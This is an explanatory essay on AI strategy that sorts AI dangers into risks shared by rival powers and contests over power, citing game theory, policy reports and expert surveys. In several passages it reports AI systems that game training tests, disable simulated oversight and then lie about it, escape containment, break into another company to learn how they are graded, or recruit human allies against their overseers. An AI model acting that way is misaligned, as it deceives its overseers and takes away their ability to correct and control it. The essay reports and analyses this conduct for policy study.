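# Shared Risks and Contests for Power in AI Strategy

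## Two kinds of problem raised by powerful AI

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and other organisations should act as AI systems grow more powerful. Much of it depends on distinguishing two kinds of problem. One kind is a danger that would hurt everyone able to build advanced AI, whoever made the mistake. The other is a dispute over who ends up with the power that AI brings.

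Two rival states can face both problems at once. Suppose each is building more capable AI. Both fear that a laboratory in one country or the other will produce a system that nobody can stop, which would do much the same harm wherever it was built. Even if the systems work as intended, the two states disagree about which of them should lead, because the leader could gain an economic and military advantage over the other.

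*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every state, while one that keeps control of a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers. A rival may see ruin either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it may threaten sabotage in both cases. The difference is large for the state building the AI. It has a selfish reason to heed a warning about losing control, because it would be among the victims, but no such reason to heed a complaint that it is about to win.

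### The actors, and what they might lose control of

Most writing on the subject focuses on states, especially the United States and China. But companies in those two countries develop the leading AI models, and both states and companies contain factions, such as a security service, a ministry, a board, or a chief executive with a loyal staff. Here, *powerful actor* means any government, company or faction able to build, direct or block the most advanced AI. Contests for power can therefore occur within a country as well as between countries. A company may resist the government that regulates it, and a small group may try to use AI against its own colleagues or fellow citizens.

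*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers shape a modern system's goals through training rather than writing them out line by line. They repeatedly adjust the system to produce more of the behaviour that scores well, but it can learn to score well without learning what they wanted, for instance by finding a loophole in the test.

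Misalignment could lead to a graver problem, *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot correct or stop them. A system would have to be able to defeat oversight, tend to do so, and be deployed somewhere that gave it the chance. Researchers have produced small versions in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they did. Some experts think full-scale loss of control is implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

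Solving alignment would leave the contest for power unchanged or intensify it, because an AI that faithfully does what its owner intends will help an owner who intends to dominate others do so.

### Schelling's three kinds of situation

The vocabulary for sorting such problems predates concern about AI. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about deterrence and limited war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He took from game theory the idea of a "game of strategy", a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and classified such games by how far the parties' preferences agree.

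In a *zero-sum* situation, one side's gains equal the other's losses. When two children divide the last slice of cake, for example, any extra cake for one means less for the other. The opposite extreme is pure common interest. Schelling gives the example of two people whose telephone call cuts out. Both want to resume the conversation and neither cares who redials, but they can still fail to reconnect, because if both call back at once, each gets a busy signal.

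Haggling lies between the two. Suppose a seller would accept 60 dollars for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to 100. Any price between those leaves both better off than no sale, so they share an interest in a deal, but each dollar added to the price goes from the buyer to the seller. Schelling called this a *mixed-motive game*. "Mixed" describes the relationship, in which each party is both partner and opponent to the other, though both may know exactly what they want.

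He also gave a geometrical version, in which each possible outcome is a point on a graph, with its value to one party on the horizontal axis and its value to the other on the vertical axis. In pure conflict the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in pure common interest they lie on a line that slopes up. In a mixed-motive situation, a line joining at least one pair of points slopes down, and a line joining at least one other pair slopes up.

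The two states from the opening fit this last description. Take three outcomes: state A leads with its AI under control, state B leads with its AI under control, or a catastrophe ruins both. The line joining the two safe outcomes slopes down. The line from the catastrophe to either safe outcome slopes up if each state prefers its rival's safe success to the catastrophe. The same three outcomes will therefore look zero-sum to an official who thinks only about leadership and like a common cause to an engineer who thinks only about the catastrophe.

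Another of Schelling's examples shows that the same setting can present different kinds of problem, depending on the payoffs. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching Holmes, they are in pure conflict. If both win by ending up at the same station, whichever it is, they have a problem of pure coordination. If both need to meet but each prefers a different station, their motives are mixed. Likewise, calling a situation an "AI race" does not settle which kind it is, because that depends on what the racers stand to gain and lose.

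What the parties should tell each other also depends on the payoffs. In pure conflict they benefit from secrecy, while in pure coordination they benefit from revealing their plans. In a mixed-motive situation, they may have good reason to hide some things and a pressing need to reveal others.

Schelling thought pure conflict was rare and would arise only in a war of complete extermination. He used "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values, which is often possible by accommodating an opponent. There are reasons to doubt that this fully applies to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the view that states with no authority above them try to preserve their *relative* power, and an actor that cares mainly about its rank has less to gain from a bargain that helps both sides. Schelling's theory also assumes that the parties are calculating and have consistent preferences. He conceded that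 this assumption might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it, and it is hard to apply to a government of quarrelling factions.

In a preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British Labour minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey had long known that conflict and common interest could exist together, but until he read Schelling he had thought they were "essentially separable". With AI, it is similarly tempting to deal with loss of control and the contest for power as if they were unrelated.

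### How the distinction entered AI strategy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated both problems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a term he uses for AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the book is about how the makers of such a system could get it to do what they want. A later part discusses collaboration among the makers and describes how a contest between them can increase the shared danger. A team that fears being overtaken has a reason to hurry and to spend less on safety, even if the fear is mistaken. The Allies rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to building one.

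*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the part of Bostrom's book on collaboration, lists the benefits he expected collaboration to bring, including more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety, and a fairer division of the results. Because a formal international project seemed premature, Bostrom proposed starting with a moral norm, the *common good principle*. It holds that anyone who builds superintelligence should do so for everyone's good, guided by moral ideals that most people accept.

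The principle aims to reduce the shared danger by easing the contest over power. If everyone stands to gain from any project's success, nobody has much reason to fight over being first. One way to put this into practice is Bostrom's "windfall clause", under which a firm would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that evenly to humanity. Promising this now would cost firms little, because hardly any expects to reach the ceiling. Bostrom also argued for acting early, while nobody knows who will win, because a clear front-runner would see less to gain from sharing.

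Bostrom argues in part that the prize could be so large that self-interest should favour a deal, since most people would prefer a guaranteed share of a vast fortune to a tiny chance of owning all of it. He acknowledged that this argument is weaker for people who care about rank, because they cannot all come top, however large the fortune. A participant in the reading group objected that everyone will endorse the principle beforehand, but whoever gains an advantage is then unlikely to share it, least of all with enemies. Bostrom's only answer to this is the hope that a norm adopted early will be established by then.

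Miles Brundage, whose comments the guide reproduces, questioned the link between racing and danger. Firms might invest in safety because customers reward it, and for AI that works closely with people, safety and usefulness might go together. Where this is true, a contest does less harm to the common interest than Bostrom feared.

In his 2021 Cold Takes blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky recast the distinction as a choice between two ways of looking at the future. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing transformative AI too fast or too carelessly. The "competition" frame focuses on which governments, companies and people develop it first, since they may make the decisions that shape everything afterwards.

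According to Karnofsky, the choice of frame changes what people do, and people who take one frame may see work that the other camp considers important as harmful. Those who take the caution frame want better relations between the major powers, less money rushing into AI research, and laboratories that think hard before they publish or scale up their work. Those who take the competition frame often want faster development in less authoritarian countries, support for the laboratories they trust, and a more adversarial foreign policy.

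Karnofsky's frames do not match the distinction between shared dangers and contests for power exactly. The caution frame includes a fear of the contest itself, in which rival coalitions that already have advanced AI race or fight one another for influence. People can also hold the competition frame for unselfish reasons, since they may sincerely believe that the whole world would fare better under one winner than another. Karnofsky also warned that the dichotomy is a simplification, because a cautious person might favour haste now so that one country gains enough of a lead to slow down later.

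Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He wrote that helping "the good guys beat the bad guys" is more rousing than averting a disaster with no villain, and that people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured laboratory can also be lucrative. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he has a large financial stake in it because his wife is its president and a co-founder. He therefore has the kind of incentive he described in 2021, though this does not refute his argument.

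Karnofsky thinks the weight each frame deserves depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, hurrying raises the chance of the worst outcome for everyone, but if it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it, so who wins matters more. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, with answers almost everywhere in between. People with the same values could therefore still disagree about which problem to put first.

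Writers have since applied the same argument to actual policy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 opinion essay in the Cairo Review, blames a zero-sum, winner-takes-all view in Washington for US limits on chip exports to China, and says these policies have blocked progress towards international safety rules and will continue to do so. The prediction looks too strong. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, even as Washington tightened a ban on Chinese companies. Intense competition evidently leaves room for some agreement, though a statement of principle falls well short of the international safety rules discussed in the essay.

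### Three practical questions

Policymakers first need to know whether rivals can cooperate at all. Each rival benefits when the other takes care to avoid losing control of AI. But if an agreement also affects who leads in AI, the rivals have to settle how to divide that advantage, and each may suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to hold it back. In this mixed-motive situation, a dispute over the division can prevent a deal that both sides want, just as a buyer and seller can fail to agree on a price even when both would gain from the sale.

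A developer that tells its rivals how to keep an AI under control may protect everyone, but if it tells them how to build a stronger one, it gives away its lead. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* accordingly lists openness about safety techniques separately from openness about source code, science, data, capabilities and goals. This separation is useful only to the extent that methods for making AI safer don't also make it more powerful.

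Finally, a measure that works against one kind of problem may not work against the other, as controls on AI chips show. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states have an interest in keeping these chips from terrorists, and they propose tracking where the chips go. The Cairo Review essay describes how American interest in restricting computing hardware began with concern about AI misuse in general and then shifted to China from about 2021 or 2022. Many of the same tools serve both purposes. But China has reason to cooperate when the aim is to keep chips from terrorists, and strong reason to evade the controls when they are aimed at China.

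## How to tell a shared risk from a contest over power

Two rival states have a common cause in preventing a catastrophe if each would rather see the other succeed safely than have the catastrophe happen. More generally, a danger is a *shared-interest risk* if every powerful actor considers it worse than any feasible outcome that avoids it, including a rival's safe success. If even one powerful actor would accept the disaster rather than see its rival win, the danger is at least partly a contest over power.

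A risk of disaster is shared if every powerful actor prefers every feasible outcome without the disaster to every version of it. Testing this takes only one comparison per actor, between the safe outcome it likes least, which will usually be a rival's victory, and the version of the disaster it minds least. If the actor prefers the safe outcome here, it will prefer the safe outcome in every other comparison too.

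The danger therefore needs a narrow description. "Loss of control" could mean an AI that deletes a company's files before engineers shut it down, or one that nobody ever manages to stop. A government might willingly accept the deleted files to avoid a rival's dominance, so a definition that includes them fails the test, even if the unstoppable AI passes.

Whether a risk is shared depends partly on what it takes to prevent it, because a safe outcome is "feasible" only if it could realistically follow from averting the danger. If a government could avert the danger only by bombing a rival's data centres, the feasible safe outcomes would include the resulting war, which some governments might think as bad as the disaster. If inspections could avert the danger peacefully, the war would no longer count.

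### Exposure, probability and willingness to pay

Equal harm to both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be shared, though people often treat it as the test. If a runaway AI would kill half the people in one country and a tenth of those in another, both governments could still rank that outcome last. Two armies may expect equal losses in a battle for a hill, but each general may still prefer the battle to giving up the hill.

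Two countries can compete over a shared risk when they are unequally exposed to it and the damage would not be ruinous, because the country that suffers less gains an advantage over the other. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. On that view, a country that prepares well for accidents also improves its position against countries that don't.

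Parties can share a risk without agreeing on how likely the disaster is. One ministry may put the chance at one in a thousand and another at one in five, and both can still rank it as the worst outcome. They will disagree about how much to give up to prevent it, and this may be hard to settle, because the specialists in Karnofsky's survey disagreed almost as widely as possible. Agreeing on the odds also doesn't show that parties have the same interests, since a bomber and a police officer may agree on whether a bomb will go off.

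An actor's ranking of outcomes cannot be inferred from what it will give up or risk to prevent the disaster, though this is the most tempting mistake. Suppose a state values leading in AI at 10, a rival's safe lead at 6 and a catastrophe at 0. If it holds back, the rival is certain to lead safely, which is worth 6. If it races, there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Otherwise, each side is equally likely to lead, which is worth 8 on average, so racing is worth 0.95 × 8, or 7.6. The state therefore races even though it ranks catastrophe last, and it would do so at any chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent.

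The American research organisation RAND has built a mathematical model of a similar trade-off. Each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived advantage of being first against perceived risks, such as an uncontrolled AI or a war between great powers. The model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. A government that races may therefore be indifferent to the shared danger, or it may fear the danger and still think racing is worth the risk. Its behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

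### Why rivals with a common interest may still fail to cooperate

A risk can pass the ranking test and still go unmanaged. The political scientist Robert Keohane explained why in *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how states cooperate when no dominant power organises them. He distinguished three conditions that people tend to confuse.

In *harmony*, each actor pursues its own interest without regard for the others and still helps them, so nobody has to negotiate or change course. Companies are in harmony on safety if customers reward reliable AI, as Miles Brundage suggested they might, because a company that makes its systems safer to increase sales also protects its rivals.

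Without harmony, the actors' policies would get in each other's way. In *cooperation*, they adjust those policies, usually by bargaining, though one side may simply change its own policy to avoid harming the other. If they don't try to adjust them, the result is *discord*, in which each government sees the other's policies as an obstacle and holds the other responsible for it. Discord may create pressure for change, which may lead to either cooperation or open conflict.

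Keohane concluded that cooperation is a reaction to conflict or the prospect of it: "Without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate." Two governments that both fear a runaway AI can still come into conflict, because each may rush its own project, hide accidents and leave the expensive precautions to the other.

The last of these is free riding, and Keohane's account of it comes from the economist Mancur Olson. For example, ten AI developers might each be able to pay for a safety study that costs 3 and is worth 1 to every developer, including the one that pays. If all ten pay, each gets benefits worth 10 for a cost of 3. But a developer that pays gets back only 1 of the 3 it spent on its own study, whatever the other nine do. Each does better by leaving the work to the others, so none of them pays, even though all ten rank a disaster last and would gain if everyone paid.

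Olson's logic is strongest where each contribution is small compared with the whole, so it describes a crowded industry better than it describes the United States and China. Either country could pay for a great deal of safety research and would enjoy much of the benefit. If a study that cost 3 were worth 4 to a developer large enough to use it widely, that developer would fund it without waiting for others. But neither state alone can stop the other from taking risks. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026) argues that this requires each to have enough confidence that the other is under restraint too.

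Keohane also warned against inferring states' interests from their failures to cooperate. If discord always meant incompatible interests, the First World War must have served the interests of the Austrian, German and Russian empires, which it destroyed. Cooperation can fail even where interests are identical, as it does for Romeo and Juliet, who both want to be married but die because a friar does not deliver a letter.

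Outside pressure can change which choice is best for each side. In an example Keohane used, a prosecutor questions two arrested criminals separately. If both keep quiet, each serves thirty days, and if both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Each does better by confessing, so both serve a year. But if both belong to the Mafia and anyone who confesses can expect to be murdered, each does better by keeping quiet, even though the prosecutor's offer is the same. Inspections and penalties could similarly make cutting corners a worse choice for AI developers.

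Some discord does come from a real clash of interests, as when governments want what Keohane called "positional goods", such as high status. The ranking test helps distinguish the two explanations for a failed negotiation. If both sides rank the disaster last, better information, monitoring or enforcement may make a deal possible. If one side prefers disaster to the other's success, these will not help unless the deal also changes what that side stands to gain or lose.

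### RAND's five problems

The test can be applied to RAND's list of dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) described weapons that give one side a sudden advantage, broader shifts in power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act independently, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

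*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), a later RAND paper, examines the incentives these problems create. It warns that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but says that AGI could also give both reasons to cooperate. It argues that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both better able to avoid bad outcomes. Because such cooperation is unlikely to come about by itself, the paper calls for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort". In Keohane's terms, it sees room for cooperation but no prospect of harmony. The room for cooperation varies considerably from one problem to the next.

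**Wonder weapons.** Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that it makes a "splendid first cyber strike" possible. The state that has such a weapon welcomes it, so the weapon fails the test for a shared risk. Its rival has a reason to build one first, sabotage the project or attack before the weapon is ready.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models these incentives as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse and the situation less stable. Both sides share an interest in avoiding a war that starts because one of them wrongly believes the other is about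 to get a wonder weapon.

**Systemic shifts in power.** AGI might also change the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. Hiding from an enemy might become harder, for example, or large numbers of cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones. Relative position matters most here, and no powerful actor has a reason to regret a shift in its own favour. Economic growth is a partial exception, since rival countries could both become richer.

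How much power a state would gain by building AGI first is uncertain. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth and power by putting it to valuable uses at a reasonable cost, and might fail. States would still be competing for power, but a government that accepts this argument has less reason to think that coming second would be fatal.

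Mitre described AI as a potential "malicious mentor" that could guide an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. Both superpowers have reason to prevent this, because a small group with such a weapon could hurt either of them and neither would gain a usable advantage. This looks like one of the better candidates for cooperation, though that depends on whom each government expects the amateurs to attack.

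**Artificial entities with agency.** An AI with advanced programming skills might escape the computers meant to contain it and act independently across the internet. If nobody could stop it, it would harm its builder too, so this is the strongest candidate on the list for a fully shared risk. Even so, some powerful actors may not rank this outcome last.

Smaller accidents are less clearly a shared risk. CNAS lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways AGI could alter the balance of power between the United States and China. An accident that crippled only one country's power grid would give the other an advantage, and the unharmed country's leaders might be more troubled by the precedent than by the damage.

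**Instability.** The race for AGI might create so much tension between governments and companies that pursuing superiority sets off a war instead of deterring one. Each side wants to avoid war but also wants superiority, so their motives are mixed. They have an incentive to cooperate on hotlines, warnings and explanations of what they are doing, but it may not be enough to make them slow down. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race to intensify as part of the wider rivalry between the two countries.

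Mitre's advice to the government shows how closely these problems are connected in practice. He urged it to prepare for contingencies such as a loss-of-control scenario and a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. The same officials would presumably plan for both, though they might want to contact the Chinese government about a loss of control and would want to keep it uncertain about their plans if China got ahead.

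### Terrorism that one state expects to hit its rival

All governments oppose terrorism against themselves, but some arm groups that attack their enemies. Such a government may prefer an attack on its rival to the rival's undisturbed success, so terrorism fails the test for a shared risk.

Whether a weapon is a shared risk or part of a contest over power depends largely on whether anyone can aim it. An engineered disease that spreads from person to person is a shared risk because it will not stop at a border, so a government that helped a group make one would endanger its own people. Bombs and drones are part of the contest because they do their harm roughly where somebody sends them.

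Unfortunately, AI may at first do more to increase attacks that someone can aim. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of three factors: how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase the first two, because it supplies knowledge that attackers used to lack. They are less sure about the damage, since a plan does not provide the materials or practical skill to carry it out. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the effect could be much larger than they expect.

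These judgements concern direction, not size, and they assume that such groups will get hold of capable AI. Evidence from older technology gives that assumption some support. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Kempkey and colleagues note that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

A sponsor may also overestimate its control over the group it sponsors. Kempkey and colleagues think autonomous weapons and faster decisions could erode patrons' ability to deny involvement and the gap between their orders and the group's actions, both of which have helped patrons restrain the groups they back. If an attack led to war with the rival, the sponsor would have caused an outcome it considers far worse than leaving the rival alone. The two may therefore share a larger interest in controlling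 AI-aided terrorism than the sponsor realises. To act on that interest, the rival would have to persuade the sponsor that the attack would not stay contained.

### Accidental escalation

Few risks in international politics are as fully shared as a nuclear war started by a false alarm or a misunderstood manoeuvre. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement in which the United States and China said that people would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to give up any weapons.

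AI could make such accidents more likely through smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the conflict then fail. The last of these can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts to calm a conflict succeed nine times in ten. If faster weapons and faked videos reduce this to eight in ten, failures rise from one in ten to two in ten, and the chance of a great-power war doubles.

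No Cold War proxy conflict grew into a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high throughout and that war was avoided because the risk was managed, at times only barely. Leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other, and both sides recognised that certain lines were too dangerous to cross. AI may give leaders less time to decide and make it harder to know what is true, though it may also help governments manage a crisis.

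Even here, states compete, because one can use the shared danger to coerce another. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government sends ships towards a blockade, knowing that neither side wants a war but that one might start anyway, and hopes the other side will be the first to find the risk unbearable. Both governments rank nuclear war last, but each wants the other to make the concessions that avoid it. They can agree much more readily on measures against pure mistakes, such as a faulty sensor, than on measures that would make it impossible to frighten each other.

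### AI cyberattacks

An AI that finds flaws in software could protect everyone or arm its owner, depending on whether the owner reports the flaws or keeps them secret. Because countries use much of the same software, when an American agency reports a flaw to the manufacturer, the repair protects Chinese hospitals as well as American ones. The agency could instead keep the flaw secret and use it against Chinese networks, but that would leave American hospitals open to anyone else who finds it.

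A state will fear a crippling cyberattack on its own banks but may want the ability to attack its rival's. Such attacks are part of the contest for power, as is espionage. A government may also tolerate criminals at home as long as they rob only foreigners. States share the danger of attacks that spread further than anyone intended. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, struck Ukraine first and then disrupted companies across the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft.

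A more capable AI might shrink the shared part of the problem by letting attackers choose their targets more precisely, or enlarge it by letting malware adapt and spread by itself. If the malware escaped its makers' control altogether, the case would become an example of Mitre's problem of artificial entities with agency.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some dangers have no moment of disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it.

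Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they cannot function without human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power to make demands. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to give wage earners a say. The losses also reinforce each other, since people who matter less to the economy have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that would restore their economic role. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this process could permanently disempower humanity.

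Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class dangers of this sort as "systemic risks", which arise from the way AI fits into society and which no single actor intends. These risks include the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they once did themselves. Grey and Segerie also observe that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem.

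In the early stages of gradual disempowerment, the owners of AI companies get richer and officials get more obedient staff, so both groups would much prefer these stages to a world in which somebody had stopped the process. If competition later forces them to leave their own decisions to AI, because a company or ministry that insists on human judgement is too slow to survive, they lose as well. The final stage could therefore pass the test for a shared risk even though every earlier stage fails it.

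The final stage might also never come. An elite whose AI reliably obeyed it might keep its own authority indefinitely and see no reason to worry about anyone else's. The loss of influence would then be a distributive conflict throughout, with most of humanity losing. The ranking test counts only powerful actors, so it can identify what those actors have a selfish reason to prevent. It doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, since a future that suited every government and AI company might be terrible for everyone else.

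### Splitting the cases

Most of these dangers need dividing before the test gives a useful answer.

| Case | What powerful actors have a common interest in avoiding | What they compete over |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A war that starts from a mistaken belief that the other side is about to get one | Who gets the weapon first |
| Systemic shifts in power | Economic collapse or war during the change | Military and economic rank |
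| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | A disease or other weapon that nobody can aim | Who controls access to AI, and at whose expense |
| Artificial entities with agency | An AI that nobody can stop | Who pays for prevention, and who gains from an accident confined to one country |
| Instability and accidental escalation | A nuclear war that nobody chose | Who backs down in a crisis |
| AI-aided terrorism against a rival | Attacks that spread, or that drag the sponsor into a war | Damage to the rival |
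| AI cyberattacks | Malware that spreads through software everyone uses | Espionage, sabotage and the ability to strike first |
| Gradual disempowerment | A final stage in which elites lose control too | Wealth and authority along the way |

The mix of shared risk and contest varies from row to row. Systemic shifts in power are close to a pure contest, while an AI that nobody can stop is close to a pure shared risk, provided the actors do rank it as the worst outcome. A government can cooperate on one part of a case and compete on another, but its rival will see both. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension. It recommends that the United States set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A Chinese official who has read both recommendations has some reason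 to wonder whether American delegates to a safety meeting are there to gather intelligence.

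## Whether every powerful actor wants loss of control prevented

An AI that nobody can stop is the strongest candidate for a danger that rivals share. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else, although they disagreed about how likely one was. From there it is a short step to the claim that every powerful actor wants to prevent loss of control. The claim has four premises:

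1. Loss of control would harm every powerful actor.
2. Every powerful actor believes it is likely enough to matter.
3. Every powerful actor considers it worse than a rival's victory.
4. Every powerful actor would bear costs to prevent it.

Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others are met. A president may agree that a runaway AI would be ruinous but think it will never happen, and a company may fear one intensely but refuse to delay a product to reduce the risk.

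### Who would lose

Paul Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon afterwards. Under this definition, powerful actors would lose more than most people in a takeover, because they have more power to begin with.

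A few people might not mind if humanity lost control of AI. Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought writes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that some humans may not care about human extinction in itself. He cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who uses the word *successionism* for views that could lead someone to this position. For example, a person might regard AI systems as humanity's rightful heirs.

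Successionism is only a limited exception, because someone who wants wise and happy machines to inherit the Earth has no reason to welcome just any AI that escapes, since it might care about nothing of value. An owner who deliberately hands power to an AI hasn't lost control of it in the usual sense, because the AI is doing what its owner wished. Everyone else would still face a takeover, though, and a shared fear of accidents would not restrain the owner. Davidson does not name any government or company that holds successionist views.

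Partial losses of control are a bigger difficulty because they hurt some actors much more than others. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says they did it to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI's loss of control harmed Hugging Face, and OpenAI's competitors may have gained from its embarrassment.

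An AI might also give some people a reason to side with it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that a system trying to undermine human control could "recruit human allies" or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, the public might not know whether the government was fighting a rogue system or abusing its own powers. Generals would welcome an AI's help in winning a civil war, and might learn only later that the AI no longer needed them.

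Powerful people can also lose out slowly. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. The comparison suggests that today's elites could lose their power too, but that they can remain quite comfortable as they lose it. A figurehead king keeps his palaces, and a ruler who expected to be treated as well after losing control to AI might well prefer that to defeat by a foreign enemy. Only a severe and total loss of control would clearly harm every powerful actor.

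### How likely people think it is

Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The most detailed recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

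Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions.

On average, the experts gave AI misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed and 9 per cent with precautions. For the concentration of power among those who own or control AI, the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. They therefore considered concentrated power about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe, and expected precautions to reduce that risk by slightly less.

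These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a "catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do.

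Some of the best-known estimates come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his in September 2026 in support of a colleague who had just resigned. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. Christiano gave his to the podcaster Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects others, including those of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

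| Event | Period | Estimate | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Christiano, November 2026 (Patel) |
| Human extinction from AI | Next ten years | Above 10% | Hubinger, September 2026 (Marcus) |
| Human extinction from AI | None given | 10–20% | Hinton (Axios) |
| Things going "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Amodei, 2025 (Axios) |
| Catastrophe from misaligned AI | By 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with precautions | Saeri and colleagues, autumn 2025 |
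| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars | By the end of 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 |

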